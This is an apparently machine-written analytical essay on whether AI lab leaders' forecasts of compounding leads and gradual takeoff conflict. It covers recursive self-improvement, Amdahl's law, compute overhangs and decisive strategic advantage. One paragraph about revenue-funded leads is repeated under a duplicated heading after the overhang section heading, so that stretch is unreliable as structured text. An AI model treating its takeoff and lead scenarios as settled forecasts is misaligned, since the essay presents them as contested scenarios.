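# Whether AI lab leaders contradict themselves on runaway leads and gradual change

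## What the two kinds of claim say, and when they would conflict

Leaders of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) have made two kinds of forecast about the technology. One describes a compounding lead, which grows because the leading company's better AI speeds up its own research more than rivals' AI speeds up theirs. The other is the gradualist forecast that AI's capabilities, or their effects on the world, will arrive in a smooth series of steps, even if the steps are quick. Leaders who make this forecast often also expect several companies to reach those capabilities.

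Anthropic has made both kinds of claim. In a 2023 document for investors, which TechCrunch obtained and AIwire (2023) quoted, the company said that those training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that AI would not become a monopoly and would settle at "three, maybe four" companies, much as cloud computing has.

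Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Fortune reports that they left OpenAI partly because they thought it was putting too much emphasis on commercial products. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. All three companies are working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. OpenAI's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Amodei prefers to talk about a "country of geniuses in a data center", which is a much more demanding standard.

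### Four questions that "takeoff" runs together

Much of the argument uses the word "takeoff", meaning the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. People call it slow or fast depending on how long it takes. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, a running set of notes on a web forum, lists "fast" and "slow" takeoff among widely used concepts that Larsen thinks are bad because they are so unclear. He has a point, since someone who predicts a slow takeoff may be talking about how fast capability grows, how far ahead the leader is, how fast the world changes, or how many developers reach AGI.

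The most common confusion about capability growth is between smooth and slow. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a takeoff without jumps. It begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends, 18 months later, with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Because better models speed up the research, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Gan offers these numbers as a scenario, not an estimate. Someone living through those 18 months could truthfully call the progress smooth and the end of it an explosion.

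How far ahead the leader is and how fast AI improves are separate questions, though people often infer the lead from the speed. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a project can start a gradual takeoff ahead and stay ahead. It was a response to people who reasoned that a single project could win everything only if AI improved in a sudden leap, because gradual progress would leave many projects close together. Kokotajlo later found a serious flaw in his argument, discussed below, but the two questions remain distinct.

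How fast the world changes depends on diffusion, the spread of an existing technology into firms, public services and daily life. A hospital does not change on the day a lab finishes training a model. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* says that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates", for example, or learn in a weekend what a drug does over decades of use. A forecast of slow diffusion is therefore compatible with either fast or slow progress inside the lab.

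The claim that several companies will reach AGI leaves open how large a lead the first will have. It would be true if three companies reached AGI in the same month, and also if the first had it for two years before the others did.

### How AI research could feed on itself

The mechanism usually proposed for compounding leads is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build their own successors, fully or in part. Anthropic uses the term only for an AI that develops its successor with full autonomy, and writes in its report that "we are not there yet". The report also describes AI that already speeds up Anthropic's work under human direction, which counts as partial RSI under the wider definition above. OpenAI published its own concerns about the idea in December 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

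*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into two steps. Better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the enlarged workforce produces better AI systems. The paper, whose authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, also lists factors that work against this loop. Easy discoveries run out. Experiments need data and compute, meaning chips and the power to run them. Some tasks resist automation, and some processes take time, such as long training runs, which can last three months or more. Compute is a particular constraint for a lab because, as Gan points out, the same chips have to serve paying customers, train stronger models and support safety research.

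Chan and colleagues use r, the returns to research effort once AI does all the research, to compare how fast the workforce grows with how fast discoveries get harder. If r is below 1, discoveries get harder faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at a constant rate, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays there. They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, based on limited data. If r held at those values and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

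That condition is far from certain, and informed people disagree about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Their estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. So a forecaster can take runaway progress seriously and still think slower progress is more likely.

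### Why faster parts need not make a faster whole

The standard tool for thinking about hard-to-automate tasks is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Let p be the share of the original working time that a new tool speeds up, and s the factor by which it speeds that share up. Then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

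Suppose AI makes 80% of a lab's work ten times faster. The other 20% still takes 0.2 of the original total time and the faster part now takes 0.08, so the lab finishes in 0.28 of the time, or about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI made the 80% instantaneous, the lab would be only five times faster. The limit is much lower when AI speeds up a small share of the work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives the example of a stage that makes up 20% of a job. Speeding that stage up 20 times makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster.

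This is why the amount of code an AI writes is a poor guide to a lab's research speed-up, the factor by which AI tools raise its overall rate of progress. Anthropic reports that as Claude produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to AI-assisted work in general, with human thought about unfamiliar problems as the untouched share. Adding AI agents does not shorten that part, but it may let an organisation take on more routine problems at once. The simple formula leaves out this gain because it models a single job.

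Amdahl's law gives the gradualist a good argument for any given state of the technology, but it is weaker as a forecast because p, the automated share, can change. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both the share of tasks AI can do and how well it does them as depending on the level of AI technology. If the automated share in the example above rises from 80% to 95%, still at ten times the speed, the overall speedup rises from 3.6 to 6.9 times and its ceiling from 5 to 20. A person who expects research to hit bottlenecks and a person who expects it to run away may therefore agree about the formula but disagree about how quickly AI will become able to do the remaining tasks.

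The same arithmetic applies outside the lab, where p is often much smaller. AI might shorten the design of a drug from years to days, but the clinical trial might still take nearly as long as before. Someone can therefore expect a high ceiling in AI research and a low one in medicine without contradiction.

### Time lead and capability gap

The leader's advantage can be measured in two ways, and the two measures can change differently. The time lead is the number of months the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is how much better the leader's AI is than the follower's on the same date.

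Suppose two labs follow exactly the same path, with one three months behind the other. Let A be capability and t be a lab's position on the path, in years. When the follower is at t, the leader is at t + 0.25.

In the first version, capability grows exponentially (A = e^t), and the leader is always about 1.28 (e^0.25) times as capable as the follower. In the second version, capability grows faster than exponentially (A = 1/(1 − t)). The rate of improvement is proportional to the square of capability, so a lab with twice the capability improves four times as fast.

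| Follower's position (years) | Exponential: follower, leader | Ratio | Self-accelerating: follower, leader | Ratio | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.00, 1.33 | 1.33 | 3 months |
| 0.25 | 1.28, 1.65 | 1.28 | 1.33, 2.00 | 1.50 | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 1.65, 2.12 | 1.28 | 2.00, 4.00 | 2.00 | 3 months |
| 0.7 | 2.01, 2.59 | 1.28 | 3.33, 20.0 | 6.00 | 3 months |

In the self-accelerating case, the follower improves as fast as the leader did at the same stage and stays the same amount of time behind, yet the leader goes from a third better to six times better. A lead in capability can therefore compound while the lead in time never grows. The formula goes to infinity at t = 1, so it can only describe part of the path, and one of the frictions would eventually slow the growth.

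Kokotajlo acknowledged in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that he had missed this distinction in 2019. DSA means decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to make world domination possible. To correct the mistake, he compares the labs to two identical cars that accelerate one after the other up a ramp to a highway. The distance between them grows, but if the second car entered three seconds after the first, it is still three seconds behind at the top.

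"Nobody will catch up" is therefore true in both versions of the model if it means that no rival will ever be level with the leader, but false in both if it means that rivals will never reach what the leader has today, since they get there in three months. How much those three months matter depends on what the leader can do with them. Kokotajlo thought that a 30-year technological lead might have been decisive during the industrial revolution, and that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years probably would be in a takeoff 10 to 100 times faster. These are guesses from analogy, but they explain why someone might worry about a short lead.

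The constant three-month lead rests on the assumption that each lab's speed depends only on its own level of capability. In practice, several things would make that false. Tools that the leader keeps to itself would lengthen its lead. If they let the leader cover 1.2 years of the path in each calendar year while the follower covers one, a three-month lead becomes almost five and a half months after a year. More chips would also lengthen the lead, though perhaps less than proportionally. In Gan's model, quadrupling the compute for research only doubles the pace at a given level of capability. Economists still dispute whether chips are what holds research back.

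Copying, leaks and staff who change employers shorten the lead, and so do tools that everyone can use. If a new coding model doubles both labs' pace on the same day, the follower covers what was a three-month gap in six weeks. Kokotajlo compares this to a strong wind behind both cars. When 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, its lead in ideas grows slightly but its lead in clock time shrinks dramatically. This was the flaw in his original argument, and it is also a problem for any lab that expects to pull away while selling its best tools to the public. Amodei acknowledged the problem to Patel, saying that Anthropic was "not perfectly good" at keeping other AI companies from using its models internally.

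However, Gan shows that when a follower relies on copying, its calendar lag (the time since the leader was where the follower is now) can differ from the time it needs to catch up. In his example, a country six months behind initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's know-how. If the leader halts, the country needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less left to copy as it gets closer. With the leader's compute, it would need only 4.4 months. Gan takes the 6- and 12-month figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they illustrate the mechanism but are not measurements.

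### When two statements contradict each other

Some apparent contradictions disappear because one of the two statements is not a forecast. OpenAI's 2023 essay says that a gradual transition to AGI is "better than a sudden one" and that a slower takeoff is "easier to make safe". Both are preferences, not predictions that the transition will be gradual. The essay's forecast leans the other way, since OpenAI expects the transition to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages" even if it starts slowly.

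A single sentence can express both a preference and a forecast. *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, calls early AGI followed by a slow takeoff the "safest quadrant" of four possibilities, which is a judgment about safety. It bases this judgment partly on a prediction that an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely because there would be less of a compute overhang, a stock of chips so large that a new method could be scaled up at once and cause a sudden jump. Evidence about chips could refute that prediction without changing the preference for an early start and a slow takeoff.

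Even two real forecasts conflict only if they are about the same subject and cover the same period. A claim about the leader's capability and a claim about how quickly hospitals adopt AI have different subjects, as do a claim about the capability gap and a claim about the time lead. Smooth progress until 2027 is compatible with a runaway lead afterwards. A person who predicts one thing in 2023 and the opposite in 2026 may only have changed their mind, which is a fair reason to ask for an explanation but is different from holding both views at once.

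Finally, the two claims conflict only if they assume the same conditions. "If AI automates research, the leader will pull away" does not contradict "several labs will stay close" if the second speaker assumes that people still direct the research. A claim that something is possible is even weaker than a conditional one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind report that calls it "plausible" that automated research will lead into a phase of accelerating growth. A person can agree that this is plausible, put it at 18%, and consistently forecast steady progress.

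By this test, the two Anthropic statements conflict less than they seem to. The investor document refers to "companies" in the plural, which could mean that a handful of leaders will leave everyone else behind. That reading fits Amodei's three or four rather well. The wording also allows for one company leaving even its nearest rivals behind, as an investor in a single company might hope, but that reading fits much worse. An unmistakable conflict would need more precise claims, such as that the first lab's time lead over the second will lengthen every year from 2027 to 2030, and that the top three labs will reach each new level in the same month throughout those years.

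## 2023: Anthropic's forecast to investors and OpenAI's preference for a slow takeoff

Anthropic made its forecast about a runaway lead while it was raising money. In early April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a slide deck that the company had prepared for its Series C, typically a startup's third large fundraising round. According to AIwire's summary of the report, Anthropic hoped to raise $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter a dozen industries.

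Anthropic planned a model called Claude-Next, which would be ten times more powerful than the AI of the day and cost $1 billion over 18 months. That was more than the $704 million the company had raised in its first two rounds. Training would take about 10^25 FLOPs, or individual arithmetic operations, on tens of thousands of chips. Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer, would have needed about three and a half months at peak speed. OpenAI may already have used as much computing to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The blogger Scott Alexander later gave 10^25 FLOPs as a plausible figure for that model in Astral Codex Ten's *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion*. If so, any large gain over GPT-4 would have had to come from better methods, not more computing.

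Anthropic's prediction about leads concerned the models that would come after Claude-Next. It said it believed that "companies that train the best 2025/26 models" would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". On an 18-month schedule, Claude-Next would have arrived around the end of 2024, so at most it could put Anthropic in a position to train one of those later models. The prediction also gave investors a reason to hurry, since under that forecast money that arrived in 2027 would be too late. By May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was describing OpenAI as "playing catch-up" with Anthropic, but that does not show that OpenAI was too far behind to catch up.

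### Where the lead would come from

The passages that journalists published do not explain why a lead in 2026 should last. Revenue may be the reason, since Anthropic wrote just before the forecast that its models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". The money earned from that work could pay for the next model. That might matter because training costs have risen steeply. Alexander roughly estimated them at $40,000 for GPT-2, $4 million for GPT-3 and $100 million for GPT-4. If costs keep rising about thirtyfold with each generation, a company that sells little will soon be unable to afford the next model.

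However, this would not separate Anthropic from Google. Alexander thought Google or Microsoft could afford $75 billion for a model two generations after GPT-4, although it might take half the company's resources, and both had large businesses outside AI to pay for it. Google also owned about 10% of Anthropic.

Access to chips divided the field along much the same lines. VentureBeat noted at the time that OpenAI ran on Microsoft's servers, while Anthropic and DeepMind had ties to Google. The big cloud companies were limiting what other customers could rent, and some startups could not find enough specialised computers to build their own models. VentureBeat also quotes an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run just because it started first. That kind of lead depends on customers rather than better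 AI. It would have favoured OpenAI in April 2023, so Anthropic is very unlikely to have wanted to base its pitch on it.

A compounding lead in the strict sense would have to come from faster research. Anthropic's description of Claude-Next as a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching" hints at this. The phrase seems to refer to constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which Anthropic had published a month earlier, was more explicit. It said that feedback loops from using AI in AI research could make the transition to AI beyond human abilities "especially swift". Its early examples were constitutional AI, which reduced the need for human feedback, and coding models that made researchers more productive. But that passage is about the pace of the whole field, and faster progress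 across the field would not by itself put any one lab ahead.

The forecast therefore more likely rests on capital and chips, which would keep newcomers out without determining a single winner. If an entrant spent billions to catch up, the established companies might cut their prices or release a better model they had been holding back. Anthropic did not specify in the published sentence how many cycles the lead would last.

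The deck is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's publicly stated aims. In *Core views*, Anthropic warned that rapid progress might set off competitive races in which corporations or nations deploy untrustworthy systems. It generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up the field. It had also trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed.

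Anthropic's defence, in the same document, was that a lab that cares about safety has to work with the strongest AI, because some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. This is a good reason to stay near the front, but it does not require a lead that nobody can close. The forecast does make the defence more urgent, because if latecomers could never catch up after 2026, a safety-minded lab that fell behind in 2025 would have permanently lost its chance to work with the strongest AI.

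### Why an early start might mean a slower takeoff

### Where the lead would come from

The passages that journalists published do not explain why a lead in 2026 should last. Just before the forecast, Anthropic wrote that its models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy", which suggests that the reason is revenue. A model that does paid work earns money to train the next one. That might matter because training costs have risen quickly. Alexander roughly estimated them at $40,000 for GPT-2, $4 million for GPT-3 and $100 million for GPT-4. If costs keep rising about thirtyfold with each generation, a company that sells little will soon be unable to compete.

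OpenAI had published *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, a few weeks before the deck became public. Altman, who wrote it, described four possibilities, in which AGI comes soon or far in the future and the takeoff that follows is slow or fast. He preferred early AGI and a slow takeoff, partly because a slow takeoff would leave more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt. Coordination also seemed easier to him if AGI came early.

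Altman did not explain his other claim, that an early start would mean less of a compute overhang and so a slower takeoff. Alexander reconstructed the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, drawing on similar debates he had heard, not on anything OpenAI had told him. In his account, an AI's abilities depend on how much compute it has and how well its algorithms use it. If researchers push hard now, they find the easy improvements in algorithms early and are then limited by the supply of chips. That supply grows slowly and visibly, because a company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to raise $1 billion for bigger ones. So when AI somewhat smarter than people arrives, its developers have to wait before they can build something much smarter, and they can study the weaker system in the meantime.

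If researchers hold back, chips get cheaper and more plentiful while the easy improvements stay undiscovered. The first AI that is smarter than people could then find those improvements itself and quickly become far more capable, perhaps before anyone noticed.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose the first AGI arrives today and needs half of the world's computing capacity. Its developers could at most double its compute immediately. Alexander cites an estimate that world capacity doubles every 18 months, or grows about a hundredfold in ten years, so increasing the AGI's compute 200-fold would take about a decade. If the same AGI arrived ten years later, it would need only 0.5% of the world's capacity, and anyone who could get the chips could increase its compute 200-fold on the first day.

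The argument is weak because its example keeps the algorithms fixed. An AGI that made its own software a hundred times more efficient would not need to wait ten years for chips. Altman allowed for this in the same essay, writing that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress could cause major changes "surprisingly quickly". That is compatible with the overhang argument, because an early start might make the takeoff slower than it would otherwise have been and still leave it very fast. How much slower depends on whether chips or ideas limit research more.

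Starting early also has a drawback, because it gives up time before AGI to gain time after it. Alexander noted that forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, had moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031 within about a year, though he thought they had overreacted. If those dates were right, safety researchers would lose twelve of their twenty years. An extra year of working with near-dangerous systems may be worth several with chatbots, but the trade would have to be very favourable to make up for losing twelve. One researcher told Alexander that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did.

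Altman's wish for a "gradual transition" rests on a separate practice, releasing each model as it comes, so that people and governments can get used to AI while the stakes are still fairly low. Alexander objected that a company with this aim would release a model, wait for society to adapt, and then release the next. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 soon afterwards. He thought OpenAI was gradual only in that it did not do lots of research in secret and release it all at once. Frequent releases make each step smaller but don't lengthen the time between steps.

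Alexander also considered the argument that a careful developer should race now to protect its lead, because a developer two years ahead can slow down by two years at the most dangerous moment without being overtaken. He did not believe that such leads last. DeepMind thought it was building a lead, but OpenAI caught up. Within months of OpenAI's recent language models, at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones, and much the same happened with image generators. This record was also strong evidence against Anthropic's forecast to investors. Anthropic would have had to argue that the coming generations of models would be different, perhaps because they would cost so much more.

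### The plan to raise trillions for chips

A year after the essay, Altman seemed to be working against its main premise. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks to raise $5 trillion to $7 trillion for a new chip venture. An analyst told GZERO Media that the upper figure was larger than the entire semiconductor industry. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely predicted that Altman would not get the money, but added that even 1% of it would nearly double what the world had spent on chipmaking equipment the year before.

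Lovely objected that Altman had argued for building AGI early so that there would be fewer spare chips when it arrived, but was now trying to make chips far more plentiful. Alexander made the same point. Under the overhang argument, AI can at worst grow as fast as the chip supply, which is reassuring only while the supply grows slowly. He wrote that people who had trusted OpenAI because of the argument were feeling betrayed.

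Altman did not address this in his public response to his critics. He told them they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why he would fail, according to *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024).

A better reply is that an overhang consists only of chips that could suddenly be turned to a new purpose. If developers use each new chip as soon as it is made, no idle stock builds up, and capability rises in step with supply. Altman's later plans fit this picture fairly well. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* that by August 2025 Altman expected to spend trillions of dollars on data centres. On his blog, Altman wrote that the build-out would take years. He also called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue", so OpenAI is unlikely to leave its chips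 idle.

This reply is a better argument for smooth progress than for slow progress. If a huge build-out cut the doubling time of the world's computing capacity from 18 months to nine, capacity would still grow smoothly, but the hundredfold increase in the example above would take five years instead of ten. Labs can also reassign the chips that serve customers. A lab that used 80% of its chips for customers could give its researchers five times as much compute overnight if it decided that AGI was worth more than this year's sales.

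Altman had also suggested in the 2023 essay that the most advanced developers might one day agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grows. If they did so while the factories kept producing at full speed, they would create the kind of overhang he had warned about. Lovely wrote that if Altman had changed his mind about overhangs, it would be good to hear it from him. Such a change would remove the contradiction, along with one of OpenAI's main safety reasons for building AGI early.

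### The Charter's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which ties the term to jobs more closely than the 2023 essay does. Well before ChatGPT, the company already feared that late-stage development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

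OpenAI worried that developers would be too close together for any of them to pause. A follower that stepped aside would give the leader time to be careful. A company with no hope of catching up gives up little by promising this, so the promise makes most sense from one that expected a close race. The same Charter commits OpenAI to staying on the cutting edge, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic gave a similar defence five years later.

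Altman's 2023 essay cited the Charter's clause on stepping aside for a rival as evidence of good incentives. Alexander called the clause a great start but asked who would decide whether a rival's chances were better than even, what counted as AGI, and which projects were safety-conscious. Without answers, OpenAI could always conclude that a rival did not qualify. In April 2026 the company published new principles that put more weight on the economic benefits of AI than the Charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*. The principles no longer mention stepping aside for a rival, index.vn reports.

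### Whether the two companies disagreed

In public texts from early 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic both expected AI to speed up its own development, and both would have liked the change to be slower. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but that it had to prepare for the outcomes it anticipated and "not the ones we hope for". Altman's preference for a slow takeoff therefore does not contradict Anthropic's forecast, which does not require a sudden jump.

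Anthropic's forecast and OpenAI's preference are also compatible on how many developers would matter. OpenAI thought that "coordination among AGI efforts to slow down at critical junctures" would probably be important. Coordination requires at least two developers near the front, which fits a small group of companies that nobody else can catch but fits poorly with a single company so far ahead that it could slow down on its own.

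They differed more sharply in how they regarded a large lead. Altman warned that an autocratic regime with a "decisive superintelligence lead" could do grievous harm, and pointed to OpenAI's cap on shareholders' returns as a way to remove the incentive to "capture value without bound". Anthropic presented a lead that nobody could close as a reason to invest. Both can be right, since the same lead could be dangerous for the world and very profitable for the leading company's shareholders.

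## October 2024 to January 2025: Amodei on the limits of intelligence and on a lasting lead

In October 2024, eighteen months after Anthropic's pitch to investors, its chief executive, Amodei, described in much more detail what advanced AI would do and how quickly. He argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* that even AI far smarter than people would have to wait for cells to grow and for governments to act. In January 2025, he raised the possibility in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that a temporary lead in AI could become a lasting one, because AI can help build smarter AI. He published both essays on his own website, and both concern the same kind of AI arriving at about the same time.

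### A country of geniuses

Amodei finds the term "AGI" imprecise and instead writes "powerful AI", meaning a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, from biology to programming. It can do anything a person can do from a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it can work by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment.

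Amodei used the word "country" because a company could run millions of copies of the model on the computers that trained it. Each copy would work at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, and the copies could work separately or together. Amodei thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer.

Amodei did not expect AGI to arrive on a particular day. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, a November 2024 interview, he compared AGI to the "supercomputers" that people might have looked forward to in 1995. Computers got much faster, but no single machine marked the start of a new era. He likewise sees AI's progress as "just a smooth exponential", a gradualist forecast about capability.

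The essay is mostly about what happens once powerful AI exists. Some people expect it to transform the world within days. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei caricatured their reasoning as a simple equation in which models build faster models and, five days later, AI has invented everything. He thinks they neglect physics, because some of these loops of improvement depend on faster hardware, which takes a long time to produce. He also thinks AI that ignored laws and governments to move faster would not lead to a good world.

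Other people expect AI to change very little, because data and social habits already limit the speed of progress. Amodei is more sympathetic to this view. Computers and the internet raised productivity less than economists had hoped, and he understood the economist Tyler Cowen to expect radical change only over 50 or 100 years. Amodei expects it in five to ten, largely because of what he has seen while selling AI to big companies and governments. Most people in these organisations resist using AI, but a few see what is coming, and they win the argument once they can point to a competitor already using it. He called this "just an instinct", and it is fairly weak evidence for a forecast about the whole economy.

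### What more intelligence cannot speed up

To get beyond instinct, Amodei borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, meaning the extra output from adding a little more of one input while everything else stays the same. For example, an air force with no spare planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes to treat intelligence the same way, asking how much being smarter helps with a task and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. He lists five things that run short.

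The speed of the outside world limits how fast intelligence can produce results. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and scientists often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next. A cure for cancer may therefore have a minimum development time that no amount of intelligence can reduce. Amodei also lists hardware, communication with people and even existing software as slow to respond.

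A lack of data may limit what intelligence can do. Particle physicists are ingenious and have plenty of theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might do little better, except by helping to build a bigger accelerator sooner.

Some systems are too complex to predict. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, which concerns how three objects move under each other's gravity. In a chaotic system like this, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends useful prediction by only about ten days.

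Human institutions also slow progress. AI that respects the law has to follow the rules on clinical trials, and it cannot force people to change their habits. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, though all three work well technically.

Finally, physical laws limit what intelligence can do. Nothing travels faster than light, a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

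Most of these limits weaken with time. Scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or find ways to make trials cheaper. Amodei therefore expects other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first and less later, though physical law alone remains an absolute limit.

### One drug, from idea to patient

His main forecast is that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, or about ten times its normal pace. Amodei, who used to be a biologist, estimates that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in the field. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that talent matters more than luck or long experiments. Biologists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another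 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. Better thinking could have removed much of that delay.

Better thinking helps less with some stages of developing a cancer drug than with others. AI could greatly shorten the first stage, in which scientists choose a target in the body and design a molecule to hit it. Scientists then have to test the molecule in living things. Growing cells takes days or weeks, animal experiments take months or more, and human trials often take years.

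Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with four spent on thinking and paperwork and six on waiting for cells, animals and patients. If AI did the thinking and paperwork a hundred times faster, the drug would still take a little over six years, so by Amdahl's law the whole project would be only about 1.7 times faster. But Amodei thinks a drug could take about a year from start to finish, which would require AI to shorten the waiting too.

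One way is to make better drugs. The average cancer drug adds only a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to find out whether it is worth taking. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the size of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs only about a ninth as many. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei hoped better statistical design would bring a similar reduction, from 5,000 people enrolled over a year to 500 enrolled over two months. Better predictions from cells and animals could also mean fewer failed trials.

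Regulators can move faster when a drug clearly works. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a March 2025 event at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he said regulation could determine whether AI takes five years or thirty to produce and distribute cures for major diseases. Some delays are much harder to shorten, such as the decades it may take to show that a drug against ageing works if no one finds a reliable early sign.

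Even if each drug still takes a year, biology can move ten times faster, because a country of geniuses can work on hundreds of drugs at once. But it cannot fit many rounds of learning into a short time, which is why Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. His forecast is gradual only compared with the five-day version.

### From chips to a durable advantage

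The second essay was a response to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose V3 and R1 models had come close to American ones in some respects at a lower cost. After R1 came out, the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia fell about 17%. Amodei disagreed with people who concluded that American restrictions on selling chips to China had failed.

Amodei starts by observing that AI improves smoothly as companies spend more on training. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million solves 20% of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million solves 40%, and one that costs $100 million solves 60%. New methods also cut the cost of reaching any given level of ability to about a quarter each year. Companies still spend the same amount or more, but on a smarter model, so whoever has the most chips can still train the best one.

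Amodei then predicts that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and will require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He says several American companies will definitely have those chips, but China will have them only if it can get around the export controls. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips. He argues that smugglers might obtain tens of thousands, but that a purchase worth $10 billion or $100 billion is much harder to hide.

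Amodei writes that if China gets millions of chips, both it and the United States will have powerful AI. If it does not, he writes, only the United States and its allies will have it, "at least temporarily". He says it is "unclear" whether that situation would last, but he sees "at least the possibility" that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can eventually help make smarter AI.

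He was less careful elsewhere. A few weeks earlier, in the Wall Street Journal article *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Amodei and Pottinger (2025), who was deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, had written that AI would "likely become the most powerful and strategic technology in history". According to CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework*, a podcast episode about the chip rules, the two also wrote that the first nations to build powerful AI "will gain a strategic advantage over its development". At CFR, Amodei said that whoever dominates AI "will have military and economic dominance everywhere". This claim is hard to reconcile with his first essay, in which he was much less confident about AI's effect on economies than about its effect on technology.

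In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei describes a lead held by a group of countries, not by one company. He expected multiple American firms to have enough chips, so the essay doesn't contradict his later forecast of three or four surviving developers. He did expect the field to narrow. Several companies could make good reasoning models in early 2025 because that kind of training was new and cheap, but he predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose.

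A week after the essay, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that "a gap greater than two years isn't feasible." By his own figures, the cost of training an equally good model falls fourfold each year, which may explain the limit. At that rate, a country with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power can match the leader's model two years later, provided it learns the new methods as quickly. The gap stays at two years as long as the ratio of computing power doesn't change.

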